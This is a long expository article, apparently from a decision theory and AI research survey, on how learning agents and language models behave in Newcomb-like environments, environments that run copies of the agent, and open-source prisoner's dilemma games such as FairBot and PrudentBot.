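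These policies matter because many learning algorithms can converge only to them. A *value-based* learner estimates the reward from each action and adjusts the estimate after every reward. It favours the actions with the highest estimates but still tries others. An *ε-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability ε it tries another. A *softmax* learner takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*/β), where *Q* is the action's estimate and β is a "temperature" that falls over time, so the learner increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate.

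If such a learner settles on a policy, its estimates approach the actual reward for each action under that policy. If another action had a higher reward, the learner would eventually discover this through its experiments and change its behaviour. The policy must therefore be strongly ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, the learner can only settle on always taking both boxes, which has the lowest average reward of any policy.

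A learner that stops experimenting can avoid this, because it may never find out that two-boxing would have given a reward of 15. Bell and colleagues prove that it must still settle on a *weakly ratifiable* policy, one whose chosen actions all give the same reward. Every policy that doesn't randomise, including one-boxing, meets this condition.

### Learners that never settle

A learner may also never settle on a policy, which is not always bad. Take an ε-greedy learner that values each option in Newcomb's problem at its average past reward and has mostly one-boxed so far, so that its estimate for one-boxing is close to 10. When it tries two-boxing, the closed box is full, so it earns 15 and switches. The predictor now expects two-boxing and leaves the box empty, so the learner earns 5 per round until its estimate for two-boxing drops below 10 and it switches back. Each experiment leads to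 roughly one further round of two-boxing, so as experiments become rarer, the learner one-boxes almost all the time, although its policy keeps flipping. If the same learner starts by two-boxing, the closed box is empty whenever it tries one-boxing, so it keeps two-boxing and earns 5 per round.

In Death in Damascus, an ε-greedy learner can never settle on a policy, because the only ratifiable policy is an even mix and this learner always favours one city. A softmax learner can reach an even mix, but Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem to keep it from settling. The problem has three actions in a cycle, and the reward for each action rises the more often the policy takes the next one. Close to an even mix, the reward for each action also rises the more often the policy takes that action itself, and this effect is about five times as strong. The even mix is the only strongly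 ratifiable policy, but when a learner comes near it, whichever action it slightly favours gives the highest reward, so it moves away again. Bell and colleagues prove that softmax learners with a falling temperature almost surely never settle in this problem, given some conditions on how they learn.

Bell and colleagues ran their experiments on simpler problems. In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, they ran a softmax learner at least 20,000 times for each of many cooling schedules. They counted a run as a success if the learner's estimate for fleeing was at least 5.5 after 5,000 steps, since always fleeing yields a reward of 5 and the best mixture yields 6.67. When the temperature fell slowly enough, the learner reliably found the mixture. In Loss-Averse Rock-Paper-Scissors, an ε-greedy learner cycled through the three moves in all five runs, staying with each move longer as the run went on.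 Bell and colleagues suspect that softmax learners never settle in this game either, but have not proved it.

A low score in a policy-dependent environment is therefore hard to interpret. A learner that ends up with 5 in Newcomb's problem may only have compared two averages that its own policy affected, without reasoning about prediction.

### An agent that compares policies

An agent can avoid the problem by estimating the reward from whole policies instead of individual actions. Aryal and colleagues built such an agent using *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory for situations in which an agent has no good grounds for assigning probabilities to some of the possibilities. The agent averages over the uncertainties it can assign probabilities to and assumes the worst about the rest.

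```
for policy in candidate_policies:
    value[policy] = min(h.average_reward(policy) for h in hypotheses)
best = the policy with the highest value
action = draw an action from best
reward = environment.step(action, best)
hypotheses = update(hypotheses, reward)
```

Each hypothesis consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset *b*. It assigns a reward function *f* the value λE[*f*] + *b*, where E[*f*] is the average of *f* under μ. When an observation rules out some possible histories, an ordinary Bayesian agent drops them, but an agent using these hypotheses adds to *b* what those histories would have been worth. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it made at the start.

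In Newcomb's problem, with 1 in the clear box and a predictor of accuracy α, a policy that one-boxes with probability *p* earns an average of 11 − 10α + (20α − 11)*p*. One-boxing therefore earns 10α and two-boxing earns 11 − 10α. With a 90% accurate predictor, one-boxing earns 9 and two-boxing earns 2. With a predictor that guesses at random, one-boxing earns 5 and two-boxing earns 6. Aryal and colleagues averaged their simulations over 1,000 episodes and found that the agent consistently chose the better policy. The same approach found the best policies in both versions of Death in Damascus and in the Coordination Game.

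The result is less impressive than it may sound, because the agent receives the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance. This leaves it nothing to learn or be pessimistic about, so the worst case is the same as the average, and any program that tried the same policies with the same formula would choose the same one. The agent's advantage in Newcomb's problem comes from ranking policies, which can also be done without infra-Bayesianism.

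The pessimism does affect the results in another of their tests. An agent chooses repeatedly between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, but in "risky" worlds the better arm sometimes loses 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky and a greedy Bayesian agent believed that only 1% were, its median loss relative to the best policy was 609.6, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct belief did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent was too cautious and lost 39.6, while a well-informed Bayesian agent lost 0.4. So far, the implementation handles only problems with a single state, a finite number of outcomes and a small set of hypotheses.

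### From a higher score to a better decision

Aryal and colleagues say that their agent outperforms agents based on classical decision theory. There are two main classical theories. *Causal decision theory* ranks actions by what they bring about, so its followers take both boxes. *Evidential decision theory* ranks actions by the average outcome given that the agent takes them, so its followers take one box if the predictor is good enough. Evidentialists have long asked causalists why, if they are so clever, they are not rich. Their argument needs three premises:

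1. One-boxers score more on average than two-boxers.
2. The difference is due to how they decide.
3. A way of deciding that predictably scores more is a better way to decide.

One-boxers score more in `PolicyNewcomb`, but not in every program that fits the story. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, points out that ranking decision theories requires a measure of their performance. His measure is the average payoff if a policymaker could set the decision theory of a whole population. Suppose the clear box holds 5 and the other box holds 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. Moving everyone from evidential to causal theory gains each person 5 from the clear box, but it also makes the predictor more likely to expect two-boxing. The move pays off if that probability rises by less than one half. In `PolicyNewcomb` it rises from 0 to 1, so evidential theory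 does better. If the predictor looks only at people's age and education, the probability doesn't rise, so causal theory does better. Neal argues that such a predictor could exist today, and that taking both boxes is then the right choice.

Where one-boxers score more, the cause might be something other than their decisions. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells imagines an observer who fills the closed box for people with blue eyes. In this example, blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else takes two. The one-boxers get rich, but only because of their eyes, and each would have been richer with both boxes. Wells thinks that Newcomb's problem works the same way, with some property of the brain in place of eye colour.

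The comparison suits a predictor that relies on a brain scan better than it suits `PolicyNewcomb`. A programmer could give a blue-eyed agent a two-boxing policy, and the agent would collect 15. In `PolicyNewcomb`, the programmer cannot switch the agent to two-boxing and keep the box full, because the environment uses only the agent's policy, so the agent's way of choosing does explain its score.

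A causalist can accept this and still deny that the higher score shows better judgement. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis replies that two-boxers never had the chance of a million, since "the riches were reserved for the irrational". In his view, the predictor rewards people in advance for being disposed to make a bad choice. A causalist would say the same of an environment that rewarded agents for being disposed to get their sums wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Two-boxing looks better in every case only if one imagines the action changing while the prediction stays the same, which they think is a mistake when the prediction depends on the agent's own decision procedure. Since each theory has its own way of imagining alternatives, they prefer to judge theories by how much agents who follow them tend to earn.

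However, comparing earnings does not always favour the same theory. Wells describes a game in which a fair coin decides whether a box holds a cheque for 6,000 or a bill for 4,000. Players can take the box for free or pay 3,000 for it. Before choosing, they can look at a light that depends partly on the coin and partly on a prediction of their choice, or pay 2,000 not to look. An evidentialist knows that seeing the light would lead her to pay for the box, so she pays not to look, takes the box for free and loses 1,000 on average. A causalist looks, takes the box for free and gains 1,000 on average.

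Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, shows how arbitrary such contests can be. In his game, a player sees a coin toss and says "up" or "down", and a demon who knows the player's strategy then guesses how the coin fell. Evidentialists say "up" for heads and "down" for tails, so the demon can infer the result, and they average 42. Followers of one causal theory always say "up", so the demon can't infer the result, and they average 127. Much of that average comes from a prize of 400 when the coin lands heads and the demon guesses tails. If the prize were below 60, the evidentialists would average more. But the two theories disagree only about what to say after tails, when that prize is no longer available. A programmer could therefore reverse the ranking by changing a number that doesn't affect the disputed choice.

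### How the scorer computes value

So far, the score has been the money an agent receives. Often, though, a person or program has to judge the agent's choice without seeing its outcome. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies an agent that tries to maximise the score it gets from an overseer. Both the agent and the overseer may follow either theory.

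The agent's own decision theory determines what it does if the overseer sees the money, but the overseer's theory determines it if the overseer sees only the action. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and the overseer sees only the action. An evidential overseer gives a score of 9 for taking one box, because it expects the agent to have earned 9, and a score of 6 for taking two. Even a causalist agent will take one box for this overseer, because its action causes the score. A causal overseer holds the contents of the closed box fixed, so it always gives 5 more for two boxes, and even an evidentialist agent will take both.

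Oesterheld's proof covers single decisions by agents that already understand their situation, but not cases in which the agent faces a copy of itself. It still applies to familiar tests such as those that grade answers to Newcomb's problem. The grader is given only the action, so whoever writes the marking scheme has to choose a decision theory first.

### What counts as the decision

`PolicyNewcomb` needs no such estimate, because it pays out what the boxes contain. A causalist and an evidentialist would agree on every number in the table for *p* = 0, 0.5 and 1, but they would disagree about which to compare. Judging agents by their average score means comparing the rows, which favours one-boxing. A causalist would instead compare the two actions within a row.

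A programmer could build the causalist's comparison into the score. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer concludes that rational people are distinguished by the wealth they create rather than the wealth they have. A simple version of this score would take the agent's earnings and subtract what it would have earned from the other action with the same contents in the closed box. Two-boxing would then always score 5 and one-boxing −5, with the environment and predictor unchanged.

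Rewarding an agent according to its policy does not quite commit a tester to evidential theory. In Aryal and colleagues' program, the agent selects *p*, its probability of one-boxing, and the predictor then uses *p* to decide whether to fill the box. If selecting *p* is the decision, it affects whether the box is full, so a causalist facing an accurate predictor would also select *p* = 1. This is the first of the two games that Wolpert and Benford found in Newcomb's problem, and causalists and evidentialists can play it in the same way. They disagree only if the agent can reconsider after the box is filled. To pose that problem, the program needs the probability that the agent will one-box after reconsidering, and the probability the agent submitted beforehand may no longer be accurate.

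## Environments that run a copy of the agent

An environment can find out what an agent will choose after reconsidering by running a copy of the agent and letting it reconsider too. The environment shows the copy the same boxes, waits for it to choose, and fills the closed box based on that choice.

```
class CopyNewcomb:
    def __init__(self, Agent):
        self.copy = Agent()

    def start(self):
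        boxes = "a clear box with 5 in it, and a closed box"
        self.closed = 10 if self.copy.act(boxes) == "one box" else 0
        return boxes

    def step(self, action):
        return self.closed + (5 if action == "two boxes" else 0), ""
```

This class differs from a Gym environment in its first method, which receives an *agent class*, code that can create as many fresh, untrained agents as the environment needs. Alexander and colleagues, who published a library of such environments in 2022, require every agent class to have two methods. `act` takes an observation and returns an action, and `train` gives the agent the reward and observation that followed an action. These methods give environments a standard way to call an agent, which Gym does not define.

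An extended environment computes the next reward and observation from the agent π as well as the history, as μ(π, *x₁y₁…xₙyₙ*) instead of μ(*x₁y₁…xₙyₙ*). It can therefore look up what the agent would do after any history, including one that contains actions the agent would never take. According to Alexander and colleagues, the Newcomblike decision processes of Bell and colleagues are a narrower class, in which the environment can look up the agent's behavior only for histories that differ from the real one in just the latest observation.

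Rewinding an ordinary environment so that the agent goes down one path and then another may not give the same information. The agent would remember the first path, and this could change what it does on the second. The programmer could also restore the agent to its earlier state, but that amounts to running a copy.

### Why ordinary environments cannot separate some agents

Alexander and colleagues call a history *possible* for an agent if each action in it is the one the agent would have taken at that point. Two agents are *traditionally equivalent* if they choose the same action after every possible history. Such agents always get the same score in an ordinary environment, which one can prove one step at a time (assuming that nothing happens by chance):

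1. The environment produces *x₁* before the agent has done anything, so both agents receive the same *x₁*.
2. A history with no actions in it is possible for both agents, so they choose the same action *y₁*.
3. The environment computes *x₂* from *x₁* and *y₁* alone, so both agents receive the same *x₂*.
4. The history *x₁y₁x₂* is again possible for both, so they choose the same *y₂*, and so on.

In an extended environment, the argument fails at the first step, because even *x₁* can depend on π. Alexander and colleagues' proof uses two agents much like the earlier pair that always press the left button. The first presses left after every history. The second does the same unless it has seen a certain observation with a reward of 0, pressed right, and then seen the same observation and reward again, in which case it presses right. Both agents always start by pressing left, so this history can't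 occur for either, and they are traditionally equivalent. But an environment that runs a copy of the agent on this history can distinguish the two and give them different rewards before either has acted.

### The Tempting Button

An extended environment can be difficult without impossible histories. In the Tempting Button, the agent enters a new room each turn, and a quarter of the rooms contain a button. If there is a button, the agent gains 1 by pushing it and loses 1 by leaving it alone. If there is no button, the agent's action doesn't affect its reward. Instead, the environment runs a copy of the agent to see what it would have done if there had been a button. The agent loses 1 if the copy would have pushed it and gains 1 if not.

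An agent that always pushes averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn, and one that never pushes averages −0.25 + 0.75 = +0.5. If an agent pushes with probability *q*, its average is

0.25(2*q* − 1) + 0.75(1 − 2*q*) = 0.5 − *q*.

Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 turns, with five random seeds each. Q-learning and DQN estimate the value of each action, while A2C and PPO adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

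| Algorithm | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 |
| DQN | −0.467 |
| A2C | −0.498 |
| PPO | −0.242 |

These results are several years old, but they show how badly ordinary learning algorithms can do in this environment. All four did worse than an agent that tosses a coin, which would average 0. By the formula above, A2C's score matches that of an agent that pushes 99.8% of the time, and PPO's matches that of an agent that pushes 74% of the time.

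This is probably because these algorithms learn from the rewards that follow their actions. When there is a button, pushing it always gives a reward 2 higher than leaving it. When there isn't one, every action leads to the same reward, so the algorithm gets little evidence connecting its losses in these rooms with pushing buttons in others.

But a low score does not prove that an agent can't predict itself. A causalist might know that it would push every button and still push the one in front of it, for the same reason that it would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A high score doesn't prove much either, because an agent that only presses some other control averages +0.5 without knowing anything about itself.

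### A reward for ignoring rewards

Another environment in the library rewards the agent for acting as it would have acted if all its past rewards had been 0. This version follows Alexander and colleagues but uses shorter names.

```
class IgnoreRewards:
    def __init__(self, Agent):
        self.copy = Agent()

    def start(self):
        return 0

    def step(self, action):
        reward = 1 if action == self.copy.act(0) else -1
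        self.copy.train(0, action, 0, 0)
        return reward, 0
```

`train` takes the previous observation, the action, the reward and the next observation. The copy learns about the agent's real actions but always receives a reward of 0.

Alexander and colleagues find this almost paradoxical, since an agent that notices the pattern and starts to ignore its rewards does so because of them. The code tests whether the agent ignores its rewards by comparing its action with that of a copy that has never received one. The copy has no evidence of the pattern, so it may well act differently, in which case the agent loses 1.

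An agent that always takes the same action gets a perfect score, since its copy does the same. Alexander and colleagues accept that their example environments are too simple to be good benchmarks, and that unintelligent agents can do well in them by luck. They therefore combine these environments with Gym environments. In one combination, the agent has to balance the pole in CartPole using either of two joysticks, which differ only in colour. It earns 1 for each step as usual, but gets −1 whenever its copy would have used the other joystick. An agent that always takes the same action would soon drop the pole.

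### The reality check

Alexander and colleagues also propose a way to modify an agent so that it does better in some of these environments. The modified agent, which they call the *reality check* of the original, first checks whether its history contains an action that it would not have taken. If not, it acts as the original would. Otherwise, it repeats its first action from then on.

For example, the reality check turns the second of the two button-pressing agents into the first. The history after which the second agent would press right is impossible, so the modified agent goes back to its first action, which is left. The reality check never changes what an agent does in a real run, because real histories are always possible, so it has no effect on scores in ordinary environments.

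Alexander and colleagues tested DQN and PPO, with and without the reality check, in two environments that were each combined with CartPole. The first was the game with two joysticks. In the second, the agent had to match a copy of itself that had half the learning rate, which is how strongly an agent responds to each new experience. They ran each agent for 10,000 episodes and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The reality check significantly improved both algorithms in both environments.

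The improvement may have little to do with self-knowledge. In the joystick game, the copy receives a record of actions by an agent that learned from rewards. Eventually, this record includes an action that the copy, which has had no rewards, would not have taken. The copy then freezes and chooses the same joystick for the rest of the run. The agent then only has to learn that one joystick is safe, which any competent learner can do without working out what a differently trained version of itself would do.

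Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that the reality check makes the environment's dependence on hypothetical behaviour trivial, but they still see something inherently self-reflective in looking back over a history and asking whether one would really have acted that way. The added code does this by running the policy on earlier parts of the history and comparing the results with the recorded actions, so the learning algorithm inside it never has to predict anything about itself.

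The Tempting Button supports this objection. It changes only the latest observation, so the copy's history contains only actions that the agent really took. Because that history is possible, the reality check does nothing, and the agent keeps pushing buttons. If the reality check gave agents general knowledge of their own behaviour, it should help here too.

A reality check could also spoil useful tests. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent would admit to a serious mistake, and starts a copy from a history in which it has just made one. If the agent would never make that mistake, the reality check would make the copy freeze, repeating its first action, and the tester would learn nothing about the agent's honesty. Alexander and colleagues know of no natural environment in which a reality check would generally lower an agent's score, although they say one could contrive an environment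 that punishes freezing.

*Pseudo-visibility* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2022) describes a modification that tells the agent what its hypothetical behaviour would be, instead of making that behaviour trivial. The paper imagines a guard in a video game who can see a player but is penalized for acting differently than if the player were invisible. The guard might ignore the player until the player is about to steal some treasure, and then decide that acting is worth the penalty. With each observation, the modified agent also receives a note of what it would do if the player were not there. Alexander and Pedersen argue informally that this should help, and they prove that the environment could supply the same note with identical results. In either case, other code makes the prediction, so success would show that the agent can use a self-prediction but not that it can make one. A more direct test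 is to ask the agent what it would do and compare its answer with a copy's behaviour. Alexander and colleagues' true-or-false environment does this, and researchers have done it with language models.

Alexander and colleagues also define an overall measure of self-reflection that combines the agent's total reward in every suitable extended environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) *V*(π, μ).

*V* is the total reward, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that implements the environment, so simple environments count for more. No program can calculate K in general. The measure also depends on the programming language, because a suitably chosen language can give almost all the weight to a single environment. The measure therefore can't be used to settle whether the reality check makes an agent more self-reflective. Alexander and colleagues think it plausible that the check does so if the programming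 language is a natural choice.

### What counts as a faithful copy

A copy is useful only if it does what the agent would do. Alexander and colleagues therefore require agent classes to be *semi-deterministic*, meaning that if a program creates two agents from the same class and trains them identically within one run, they must act identically in that run. They may act differently the next time the program runs. A semi-deterministic agent can still use randomness by reading from a list of random numbers that every copy shares and none can change.

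An agent and its copy can also interfere with each other. If they read and write the same file, running the copy may change what the real agent does next. Alexander and Pedersen describe a subtler case, in which an agent and its copy draw from the same random number generator. The agent uses one number to choose its action, so the copy gets the next one and may choose differently even in the same situation. They recommend giving each policy its own generator and advancing it only when the policy learns, not each time it chooses an action.

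Whether the copy should share the agent's random numbers depends on the problem the tester wants to pose. Suppose an agent decides by tossing a fair coin in Newcomb's problem or in Death in Damascus, where survival is worth 10. The copy can toss its own coin or use the result of the agent's toss.

| Average payoff | Copy tosses its own coin | Copy gets the agent's toss |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, when the agent one-boxes | 5 | 10 |
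| Newcomb's problem, when the agent two-boxes | 10 | 5 |
| Newcomb's problem, overall | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Death in Damascus, overall | 5 | 0 |

The first column gives the payoffs of a policy-dependent environment, and the second those of a semi-deterministic agent. In Newcomb's problem, both columns have the same overall average, but a learner that compares the two actions would learn to prefer two-boxing in the first and one-boxing in the second. In Damascus, the man benefits from tossing a coin only if Death can't foresee the result.

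### Language models with random sampling

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. A starting number called the *seed* determines all the random numbers the software's generator produces. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains why two copies of a model with the same prompt and seed should write the same text. The same prompt leads to the same probabilities, and the same random number then picks the same token. Both copies add that token to their text, so they are still identical when they choose the next one.

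A predictor that has the seed can therefore predict a model's actual choice, as in the second column above. A predictor without the seed can estimate how often the model makes each choice by running it many times, as in the first column.

In practice, even a predictor with the seed makes some errors. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker for verifying that companies run the models they say they run. Given the seed and the text so far, the checker reproduced more than 98% of tokens, and where it failed there were usually only two or three alternatives. A predictor has a harder task, because it has to write the whole answer before the model does. If it had a 98% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, it would reproduce a 100-token answer only 13% of the time.

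Setting the *temperature*, which controls the randomness, to zero makes the model always pick the most likely token, but the same prompt can still produce different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment from 2025 in which the same model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and wrote 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

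The differences come from rounding. A computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1, so the order of additions matters. Servers process several requests together, and the order of additions can change with the number of requests. A model's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

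The effect can be large for models that reason at length. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a small reasoning model at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Across these combinations, its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. With more precise arithmetic, the standard deviation fell to zero.

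Engineers can remove much of this variation, but doing so slows the model. When Thinking Machines fixed the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, a similar fix raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, made a model's main calculations identical on three generations of graphics processor. However, the problem persists in ordinary use. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that a model may still give different answers to the same prompt depending on whether the server processes it alone or with other prompts.

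Prompts that look identical may also differ. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's standard prompt template inserted the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the changed date caused up to 37.6% of prompts to give different outputs on different processors. An environment would have the same problem if it ran its copy of the agent just before midnight and the agent itself just after.

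For most decision problems, the copy only has to make the same choice as the agent, and can use different words. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation has less effect on probabilities near 0 or 1, and on short answers. A model that immediately answers "one box" with 99% probability is therefore fairly easy to copy. A model that is almost undecided, or that reasons for thousands of tokens first, is much harder to copy. For these models, a tester can run the copy repeatedly and use the results to estimate the probability of each choice.

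When the copy starts from a history that never happened, the token probabilities change, so the same seed may produce different tokens. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) reuses the random values from the real run to generate the alternative text. If nobody recorded those values, the method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) can infer values that fit what the model wrote. Both use a sampler that adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. According to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), inferring what a model would have written in this way always raises the probability of the token it actually wrote. The seed alone does not determine what the model would have done, because a different sampler could give a different answer from the same probabilities.

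### Cost

`IgnoreRewards` only roughly doubles the computation, because it keeps one copy of the agent and trains it a little further each turn. Reverse History, another example from Alexander and colleagues, rewards the agent for acting as it would if its whole history had happened in reverse order. Since the latest event comes first in the reversed history, the environment has to create a new copy every turn and train it from the beginning. Over 10,000 turns, this takes about 50 million training steps instead of 10,000, and Alexander and colleagues see no practical way to run it.

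A language model usually doesn't learn during a test. It reads its history as text, so a tester can reverse the history and send it in a single call. This makes Reverse History practical for language models, although each call has to process the whole text again.

An agent that uses a computer is much harder to copy. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that such an agent's state includes both its files and the memory of the programs it is running. Many tools undo only the changes to files, so the running programs no longer match the files. Repeating every earlier action would restore the programs, but this is slow. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) proposes splitting a running session into several live copies, because restarting from saved files takes so much time and memory that agents explore fewer alternatives.

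A copy with internet access can also affect the real agent. If the copy cancels an order in a live database, the real agent will find the order already cancelled. Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing a seed doesn't stop a web page or database from changing, and they recommend snapshots or recorded responses for tests that must be repeatable.

Some combinations of agent and environment never finish running. Suppose an agent has the code of `CopyNewcomb` and runs it to find out what is in the closed box. The code creates a copy of the agent and runs the copy to get its choice. The copy also runs the code to find out what is in the box, which creates another copy, and so on, so none of them ever makes a choice.

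## Games between programs that read each other's source code

If two rivals each decide what to do by running the other, they can fall into the same endless loop. They can avoid this by reading each other's code instead. In an *open-source game*, each player submits a program that receives the source code of the other players' programs and returns a move. The programs cannot alter one another. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a set of programs, one for each player, where no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs.

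The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs of the twin version, both players get 10 if they cooperate (leave the 5) and 5 if they defect (take it). If only one defects, the defector gets 15 and the cooperator gets 0. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium when players choose their moves directly. But when they choose programs that read each other's source code, switching programs may also change what the opponent does.

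### A program that cooperates only with its copies

The simplest program that takes advantage of this is CliqueBot:

```
def CliqueBot(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source == my_source: return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

The organiser can pass each program its own source, or the programmer can use a standard trick for writing programs that reproduce their own text. If both players submit CliqueBot, they get 10 each. CliqueBot defects against any other program, so a player who switches gets at most 5. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium.

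Suppose one player adds a comment, such as `# final version`. The comment doesn't change how the program works, but the two texts no longer match, so both programs defect and the players get 5 each. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses this example to show how fragile the equilibrium is. CliqueBot could ignore comments, but a different variable name would still make both programs defect. No general method can determine whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike.

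### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program whose choice depends on how its opponent behaves, not on how the opponent's code is written. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it.

```
def FairBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent(FairBot) == "cooperate":
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It can also express statements about programs if each program is given a number. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property *unexploitable*.

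FairBot's behavior against another FairBot is less obvious. Each will cooperate if it can prove that the other will, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem consistent with that rule. Löb's theorem, from 1955, determines which outcome occurs. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. In symbols, where □φ means "φ is provable", any system that proves □φ → φ also proves φ.

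The theorem implies that a system can prove □φ → φ only for statements φ that it can already prove. This is surprising because □φ → φ seems to express only that the system's proofs are reliable, so one might expect the system to accept it for every φ. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction. A system that could prove its own consistency would also prove a contradiction.

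Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The code of the first FairBot shows that if B is provable, A is true. The code of the second shows that if A is provable, B is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each, so if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
3. Peano arithmetic can prove step 2, since it can check the code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove "A and B".
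4. Both FairBots find their proofs, and both cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. It holds even if the two programs do not match, so they can be written in different programming languages and, within limits, use different proof systems. Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium, because no player can get a payoff of 15 from a program that never cooperates with a defector.

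*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) explains how the proof of Löb's theorem avoids an infinite regress in which each program must prove that the other proves that the first proves, and so on. The proof uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself and means "if Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate". If Ψ is provable, the system can also prove that Ψ is provable, and together these give a proof that both programs cooperate. The programs find that proof and cooperate. So if Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate, which is what Ψ means. This reasoning proves Ψ, so Ψ is provable and both programs cooperate.

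### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, so FairBot gets 10 when it could have gotten 15 by defecting. PrudentBot, also by Barasz and colleagues, cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot would cooperate even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. Like an extended environment, PrudentBot takes account of what its opponent would do in a situation that never arises.

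To cooperate with FairBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot would defect against DefectBot, which means proving that FairBot's search for a proof would fail. Peano arithmetic can't prove this. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if Peano arithmetic could prove that it has no proof of some statement, it could also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. PrudentBot therefore checks this condition in a stronger system, which adds the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom.

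The table shows what the program in each row earns against the program in each column.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| CliqueBot | 15 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| FairBot | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| PrudentBot | 15 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Barasz and colleagues compare this game to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor fills the closed box only if it finds a proof that the agent will one-box. An agent that always one-boxes gets 10, and so, by Löb's theorem, does an agent that one-boxes only if it can prove the box is full. Another agent takes both boxes if it can prove the closed box is full, and otherwise takes only the closed box. It can't find such a proof, so it one-boxes. To predict this, the predictor would have to prove that the agent's search fails, which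 is impossible in Peano arithmetic, so the box is empty and the agent gets 0 even though it one-boxes.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot and PrudentBot search through infinitely many proofs, so nobody could run them in this form. Critch and colleagues study programs that search only proofs of up to *k* characters. The table lists four of these programs and what each does against a copy of itself when *k* is large.

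| Program | Rule | Against its copy |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | Defect unless there is a proof that the opponent will cooperate | Cooperates |
| CUPOD | Cooperate unless there is a proof that the opponent will defect | Defects |
| CIMCIC | Cooperate if there is a proof that "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates" | Cooperates |
| DIMCID | Defect if there is a proof that "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" | Defects |

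DUPOC is a bounded FairBot. Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though each cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The argument is the one for FairBot with the two moves exchanged. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by a bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and they find it. Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DUPOC does against itself. About 95% wrongly guessed that the search would end without finding a proof and DUPOC would defect.

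The limit *k* on proof length matters even against very simple opponents. CUPOD cooperates with DefectBot when *k* = 10, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits in ten characters, but it finds a proof and defects when *k* = 1,000,000,000.

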